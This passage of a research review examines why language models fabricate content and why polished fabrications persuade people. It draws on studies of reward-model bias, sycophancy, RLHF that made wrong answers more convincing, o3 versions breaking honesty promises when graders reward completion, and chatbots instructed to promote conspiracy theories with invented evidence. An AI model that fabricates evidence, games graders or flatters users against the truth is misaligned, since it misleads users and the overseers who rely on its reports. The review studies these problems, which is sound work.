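The researchers solved this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the first rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had corrected spelling, so comparing them gave the correct difference of zero. Across many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many spelling errors the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as errors increased.

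Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models and found that length affected scores much less than it appeared to in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They concluded that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly a product of such comparisons. This result concerns automated scores, and people might respond to length differently.

The method works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects on the score simply add to the effect of the style. Correcting spelling fits the first condition well, because GPT-4o did it in almost every rewrite, but changing facts may not. A model might add a statistic when told to make a plain answer sound more authoritative, then remove it when told to make the answer plain again. The two versions would then differ in content as well as style, and the second rewrite would not correct this.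 A study of fabrication therefore also needs someone to compare the claims in each pair and discard pairs whose claims don't match.

If a rewrite changes only an answer's polish, the number of fabrications stays the same, so the experiment can only show how polish affects readers. To find out whether polish affects fabrication, researchers have to vary the instructions before the model writes its answer, as the Phare team did when it told models to be brief. This experiment measures the effect of the instruction, which can change both content and style.

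### Errors in the labels

All of these methods depend on identifying fabrications correctly. Dasu and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels for 138 responses to programming requests. The judge caught 42 of the 45 hallucinations (93%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 responses (5.4%), for an overall agreement of 94%.

Whether such a judge is good enough depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose the judge made errors at these rates everywhere:

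| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.3% | 2.4% | 53.8% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The errors hardly matter at the higher rate, which is close to what Dasu and colleagues found. At the lower rate, the measured figure would be more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged responses would contain no fabrication. The judge's true error rates are also uncertain. The human labellers began without seeing its decisions, but they later re-examined only the cases where they disagreed with it, which could only have increased the agreement.

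The judge's errors distort the comparison more when they depend on polish. Suppose 20% of both polished and plain answers contain a fabrication, and the judge never raises a false alarm but catches 90% of the fabrications in plain answers and only 70% of those in polished ones. The measured rates would be 18% for plain answers and 14% for polished ones, giving an odds ratio of 0.74 in favour of polish even though the true rates are equal. A larger sample would only make this wrong result look more certain. To detect the problem, researchers need to check a random sample of answers in each style, including answers the judge did not flag.

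Agreement between human raters doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible improvement over chance. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of the 120 replies they both scored. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa was (0.925 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.85, which is usually considered very good. But both raters wrongly marked all 19 requests for clarification in that sample as incorrect answers.

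The mistake was large enough to change the main result. Under the original labels, the error rate for incomplete questions would have been as high as 68%, compared with 52.0% after the correction. The researchers found the problem by checking whether the labels followed the study's scoring rules, which a kappa score does not measure.

### Confidence intervals and multiple tests

A confidence interval also has to allow for repeated questions. One common method is the cluster bootstrap. For a study with 142 questions, it works as follows:

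1. Draw 142 questions at random from the original set, allowing the same question to come up more than once.
2. Keep every answer to each question drawn, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Sadi and colleagues used this method to compare complete general questions with incomplete specialist ones. The error rates differed by 38.2 percentage points, with an interval from 23.3 to 52.2. Treating every answer as independent would have given an interval roughly half as wide, extending about 8 points on either side.

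A large number of responses also reveals less when questions are repeated. Dasu and colleagues found in their programming study that differences between requests explained 34% of the variance. If the same share applies here and each of 17 models answers every request, the 4,590 responses determine the average failure rate about as precisely as 710 independent ones would, with a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points instead of 1.4.

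Preference data can also be clustered by voter, since the same person may vote many times. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this. A chatbot can also give different answers when asked the same question again. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), who works for the marketing-analytics firm IQRush, repeatedly sent the same sets of queries to three AI search engines and found that the sources they cited changed substantially. Repeating each question shows how much of a result is due to this variation, but it cannot replace a wider range of questions.

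Testing many features of polish makes false positives likely. If 20 features have no effect and a researcher tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. All results up to the last one that meets its threshold count as significant.

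For example, suppose five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results pass, but 0.045 does not, although it would have been significant on its own. Zilinskas and colleagues used this procedure when they tested whether ten pairs of formatting features had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. The ordinary confidence intervals for two pairs excluded zero, but neither remained significant after the correction.

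The procedure cannot correct for tests that nobody reports. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines private testing on Arena, where a developer could try several versions of a model and publish only the best score. If ten versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average.

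## Why does training produce convincing fabrications?

Training teaches a language model what answers look like more reliably than it teaches rare facts, and the tests that developers use to compare models usually reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Training on human preferences can make this worse when the people judging the answers can't tell which ones are true. Still, a model that writes well does not have to fabricate. At least one newer model makes far fewer errors than an older one from the same company, mainly because it declines more questions.

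### Form is easier to learn than facts

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Spelling, grammar and layout follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so the model learns them well. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, and the text may mention it once or not at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month format and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were in the right format, but all were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

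Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that separates valid statements from errors:

1. Make a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Call the number of plausible errors *E* and the number of valid statements *V*.
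2. Label a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and an error otherwise.
3. Measure how often these labels are wrong.

The rate at which the language model itself writes errors then satisfies:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* is a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and pretraining tends to make it small.

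Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is therefore wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test, and its error rate is 0.5. The formula then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time.

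A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text very badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that good text predictors should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The expected rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text, because many such facts suggest that many others are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

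This rule doesn't explain invented references very well. Most publications appear many times, in other papers' bibliographies and on their authors' websites, so the rule predicts few errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. That would fit the audits in which models combined details from several real papers.

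### Why guessing pays

Developers could use the training that follows pretraining to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and it scores 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would average 20 points and 80 false answers, while one that always declines would score 0 and give no false answers. A vague but truthful reply, such as "sometime in autumn", would usually earn no credit either, so this scoring also favours precise details.

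A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, a guess has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, so it beats declining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0% |
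| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | −1.00 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, which could include hallucinations.

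They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once as written and once after telling the models to guess if unsure because only right answers would earn credit.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no scoring rule given | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, no scoring rule given | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined, no scoring rule given | 63.2% | 2.6% |
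| Right, told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong, told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

On a leaderboard that counted only right answers, the older o4-mini would rank higher than GPT-5-mini, despite giving more than three times as many wrong ones. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The last two rows show that GPT-5-mini could answer only slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini. Its lower error rate came almost entirely from declining to answer. When it was told to guess, its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

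The same conflict arises when developers consider adding a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
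|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did this, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. But the models were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero with the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question.

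These experiments changed the instructions and the procedure for answering, not the training. They show that accuracy scores reward guessing but don't measure how much of today's fabrication those scores caused. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

### What human raters reward

Many developers also train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model (also called a preference model) to predict those judgements. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people don't notice fabrications, this process does little to discourage them.

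Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors had only a small effect on crowdworkers' ratings of model answers. One group rated the overall quality of answers from several models, and another marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating much more than getting a fact wrong did.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, and compared the share in which they found a factual error with the share in which crowdworkers did:

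| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there, despite instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers' percentages are rough because they seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

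More assertive answers got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, so training on such ratings might make models more assertive. The evidence that it does is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere. Still, the comparison suggests that less assertive answers can also get good ratings.

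Raters may also prefer sycophantic answers, which agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had used to train preference models. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

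Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a convincing reply that agreed with the user and a truthful reply that didn't. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining the mistake, the model scored the false reply higher 95% of the time. The comparison favored the false replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 candidates using a similar preference model. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

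Another test shows how much the choice of preference model can matter. A model that was told to agree with users wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and a preference model picked the one it rated highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model picked a reply that agreed with the user about 75% of the time. An ideal preference model, which always favoured the truth, would have picked such a reply only about 25% of the time. So a truthful reply was often available when the Claude 2 preference model picked one that agreed with the user.

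Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present before it began. In other tests, choosing replies with the same preference model reduced sycophancy.

A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found a weaker preference for agreement in three sets of preference data, including votes from Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These studies measure agreement, not fabrication. A chatbot can repeat a user's mistake without inventing anything, although a convincing defence of a false belief may need made-up evidence.

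### When the reward can't tell true from false

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a small coding model wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed two simple tests.

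They then had people judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how much more often people judged an output correct after training, and how often they accepted wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
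|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the outputs' accuracy. The reading model fabricated evidence before and after training, but its early fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones were more convincing. In one case it invented quotations with statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became more convincing because they were harder to read. The students relied on their own tests instead, and the faulty programs often passed them.

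However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The reading model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward models could judge only how persuasive its argument sounded.

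When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in their reproduction of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not why its accuracy fell in the original setup. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected training would still make wrong answers more convincing.

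The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it suggests what can happen when a reward depends on how an answer sounds rather than whether it is true. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

Developers increasingly use automated graders as well as human raters. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training teaches models to do what they expect a grader to reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on made-up documents stating that graders reward finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave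 each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what the documents stated about the grader. Without these documents, it broke the promise about as often as when the grader was supposed to reward completion. The researchers found a similar trend on some other coding and alignment tasks. They did not measure fabrication, and these versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. But if a grader can't detect invented details, this kind of training could teach a model to supply them. The 9% figure suggests it could also make a model more honest if it rewards honesty.

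### Is the trade-off inherent?

Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Because models' writing has improved over the same period, this suggests that polish and truth are not inherently in conflict. Preference training has risks, but it may have contributed to the decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites research showing that RLHF and related methods reduce some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

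The benchmarks described earlier also suggest improvement, although they used different questions. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the same situation, two versions of Gemini 4 nearly always declined in 2026. But the improvement is uneven, since OpenAI was the only developer whose factuality rose steadily in Arena's data.

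Access to a search engine should help with rare facts, because the model no longer has to recall them. But neither Arena's data nor the audit by Xu and colleagues showed a clear benefit. In Arena's data, the questions differed with and without search, and the audit used limited search tools.

The unavoidable trade-off is between answering more questions and making fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline. Declining can also remove right answers, however. The consistency check removed 19 percentage points of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro's results, but also 10 points of right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Declining doesn't require worse writing, since a model can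 say that it doesn't know as fluently as it can invent a date.

Better scoring should therefore reduce fabrication without making answers less polished, at least where graders can recognise a wrong answer. They can easily check a birthday, but a literature review with forty references is much harder because they would have to look up every one.

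## Does polish make people believe fabricated content?

Polish can make people more confident in wrong answers, though content also affects their judgment. In experiments, readers trusted answers more when they were longer, sounded more confident or had citations, even irrelevant ones. Readers also rated invented answers lower than genuine ones on average. Few experiments changed the polish while keeping the facts the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the trust came from presentation.

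### Fluent errors and curt facts

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), communication scientists at Radboud University had participants read a conversation with a chatbot about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot was either fluent or curt, and its answers either contained errors or did not. Participants had to score at least 7 out of 10 on a quiz to take part, but most still missed the errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated the fluent chatbot with errors as highly as the curt one with correct answers.

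This tie is harder to interpret than it looks, because the two chatbots differed in both fluency and accuracy. The invented ratings below show two ways it could arise:

| Chatbot | Fluency and errors both matter | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, accurate | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Fluent, with errors | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Curt, accurate | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Curt, with errors | 3.2 | 4.0 |

In the middle column, fluency adds 0.8 points and errors subtract 0.8, so the effects cancel out. In the last column, readers notice neither the fluency nor the errors. If most readers missed the errors, the errors probably lowered ratings only slightly, and a small benefit from fluency would have offset that. The ratings of the other two chatbots would show which column is right, but the university's summary doesn't include them. It also doesn't give the sample size, and a small study can miss a real difference between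 two averages.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) varied the content instead. They asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with a minor hallucination and answers with a major one. The average ratings were 3.99, 3.21 and 2.43, a drop of 0.78 points at each step. Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning helped them detect hallucinations without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers.

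The two results are compatible. Nahar and colleagues compared true and false answers written in the same style, as in the first two rows of the table or the last two. Readers could mark down errors in both comparisons and still rate a fluent chatbot with errors as highly as a curt, accurate one. The errors may also have differed in how easy they were to spot. A major hallucination may contradict something most people know, while a wrong detail about a minor character in a novel may sound plausible.

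Readers could have missed most of the minor hallucinations even with an average difference of 0.78 points. Ratings vary between people and between answers, so many false answers could have scored higher than many true ones. The researchers also set the degree of hallucination themselves, so their results can't show how often people would detect the fabrications a chatbot produces in ordinary use.

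### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Fluent errors may be believable because people tend to treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that it is true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

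Repetition has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, people rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, with some statements repeated in every session. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false. A common explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process. Using ease as a clue is reasonable, since people often find a statement familiar because several independent sources have told them the same thing. But it fails when something else makes the statement easy to read. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists this "truth effect" among the weaknesses in human judgement that make language models seem deceptive.

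The colour experiment tests processing fluency directly because the words stay the same. The Radboud study is the closest equivalent for chatbots, but besides being easier to read, an eloquent chatbot may seem friendlier, more competent or more willing to help than a curt one. Any of these impressions could raise its credibility.

If processing fluency alone determined trust, people should trust longer answers less, because they take more effort to read. In the experiments on length described below, people trusted longer answers more. A more direct test of fluency would present the same claims in simple and convoluted sentences of equal length and ask readers whether each claim was true.

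If processing fluency affects trust in chatbots, it may raise belief in facts and fabrications alike, because current models write fluently whether or not they are right. Readers would then be too trusting overall, but would not necessarily prefer a false answer to a true one.

### Longer and surer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effects of length and stated confidence. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed them answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, with an explanation of each answer. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose a mix of easy and hard questions, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

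The models' ordinary explanations gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which readers did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the exam explanations also tended to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to many wrong answers.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Each participant saw a question only once, but different people saw the same answer in different styles.

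Steyvers and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there is a real difference as if there is none.

| Comparison | Effect on readers | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" against "somewhat sure" | More confident | Over 100 |
| "Somewhat sure" against "not sure" | More confident | Over 100 |
| Short explanation against none | More confident | Over 100 |
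| Long explanation against short | More confident | 25 |
| Long explanation against none | No better at telling right from wrong | 0.23 |

The last row compares AUROCs of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanations. A Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about four times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. The longer explanations therefore made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right.

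The models wrote a new explanation for each style, so the explanations could differ in content as well as polish. One question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. In the short, confident explanation, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. In the long, unsure one, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. A reader who knew some physics could have reacted to these mistakes as well as to the length and tone.

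A longer explanation can also make a good argument for an answer, which is a sensible reason to trust it more. But an explanation of a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and these readers usually could not find it. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the exam subjects. When they chose their own answers to the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

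The effect of stated confidence shows that people pay attention to hedges. That would help them if models hedged whenever they were likely to be wrong, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' study had no hedge. Confident wording may also stop people from looking for errors, which would explain why crowdworkers missed so many in the assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues studied.

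A friendly tone can have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer, even though they had fact-checking tools. In a Penn State study, people also trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Warmth is useful to study because it gives no reason to think that an answer is true, whereas a longer explanation might.

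### Citations that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to changing presentation alone. They had 303 people each ask ten questions of their choice, and used ChatGPT to answer each in up to three sentences. They then added zero, one or five citations to each answer. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants could hover over it to see the web address.

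Some participants got valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer. Others got random citations, taken from the search results for other people's questions. ChatGPT had already written the answer, so the citations could not affect its content.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They gave higher ratings to answers with citations, and one citation raised ratings about as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, although less than valid ones did. Participants checked where the citations led for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one.

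Answers with random citations that people checked got an average rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so checking may have removed the benefit of an irrelevant citation. But participants chose when to check, and those who did may already have been suspicious. The researchers also counted hovering over a citation number as checking, even if the participant never read the page. A fabricated reference could easily pass such a check because its link may lead to a real article on another subject, as most of the links in GPT-4o's fabricated references did in the study by Linardon and colleagues.

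The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the main test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. The test produced an *F* statistic (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 10.23. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variance in ratings, the effective sample would shrink by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The *F* statistic would then be about 2.8 (*p* ≈ 0.06), just short of significance. The true share is unknown, and a smaller one would leave the result significant.

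Data from real conversations point in the same direction. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from 13 models that could search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, the same method that Arena uses to adjust its rankings for style. A positive coefficient means that people tended to prefer answers with more of that feature:

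| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 |
| Length, factual questions | 0.156 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that supported the claim | 0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |

Irrelevant citations were linked to voters' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones, as we would expect if voters counted citations without opening them. But this doesn't show that irrelevant citations caused the preference, since an answer that covers more ground may be more useful and also contain more citations of both kinds. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and they had a language model check the citations in only about 800 conversations.

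Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and to reject ones that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent news. In one example, a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet with more recent information. So at least some voters may have judged whether the source suited the question, and a preference for certain sites is not always superficial.

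Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test of health chatbots in which none produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts. The article points out that references "look like proof", so a lay reader has little reason to doubt the text above them. Ding and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, but it used links to real pages rather than invented papers.

### Models told to mislead

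People can also come to believe false claims over the course of a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

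The researchers told the model to persuade people and, in all but one experiment, allowed it to lie. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such instruction, and a detail it invents may not support any particular belief. The experiments therefore show how persuasive invented evidence can be, but not how often accidental fabrications mislead people.

One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour started at 49. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supplied fabricated evidence for it, and by the end of the conversation the participant's belief had risen to 99. The researchers then revealed the deception and had a second copy of the model correct the false claims, after which the participant's belief fell to 10.

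This case was extreme, but the average effects were also substantial. The table shows how much belief changed after each kind of conversation, and the share of the models' checkable claims that the fact-checking software rated as false when they argued for a theory:

| Model | False claims when arguing for | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
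| GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its arguments for the theories raised belief about as much as its arguments against them lowered it. People did not consistently resist the arguments for the theories, even though these contained far more false claims. However, the arguments against the theories produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

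Models that fabricated more were not always more persuasive. Gemini had the highest rate of false claims but raised belief less than Claude, whose rate was less than half as high. The models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that heavy fabrication is less convincing. But a model could mislead people with few false claims. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by about 11 points. A model can do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a count of fabrications would miss.

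The instruction to be accurate worked partly because it led GPT-4o not to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory with more accurate claims, it had 64% of its usual effect. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories without telling it to be accurate, but it did so in only about a fifth of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

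People also rated the misleading model more favourably. In the first experiment, they compared as follows:

| Rating | Arguing for | Arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The difference for bias could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Trust in AI also rose slightly more after the misleading conversations. The second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, gave similar ratings.

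One sentence in the paper conflicts with these results. According to that sentence, people across all four experiments rated the model 0.23 standard deviations higher when it argued *against* a theory, counting only conversations in which it followed its instructions. The first two experiments found the opposite, so the difference in the other two would have to be roughly 0.7 standard deviations to produce this overall figure. That is much larger than any rating difference reported for the first two, so the sentence may have the direction reversed.

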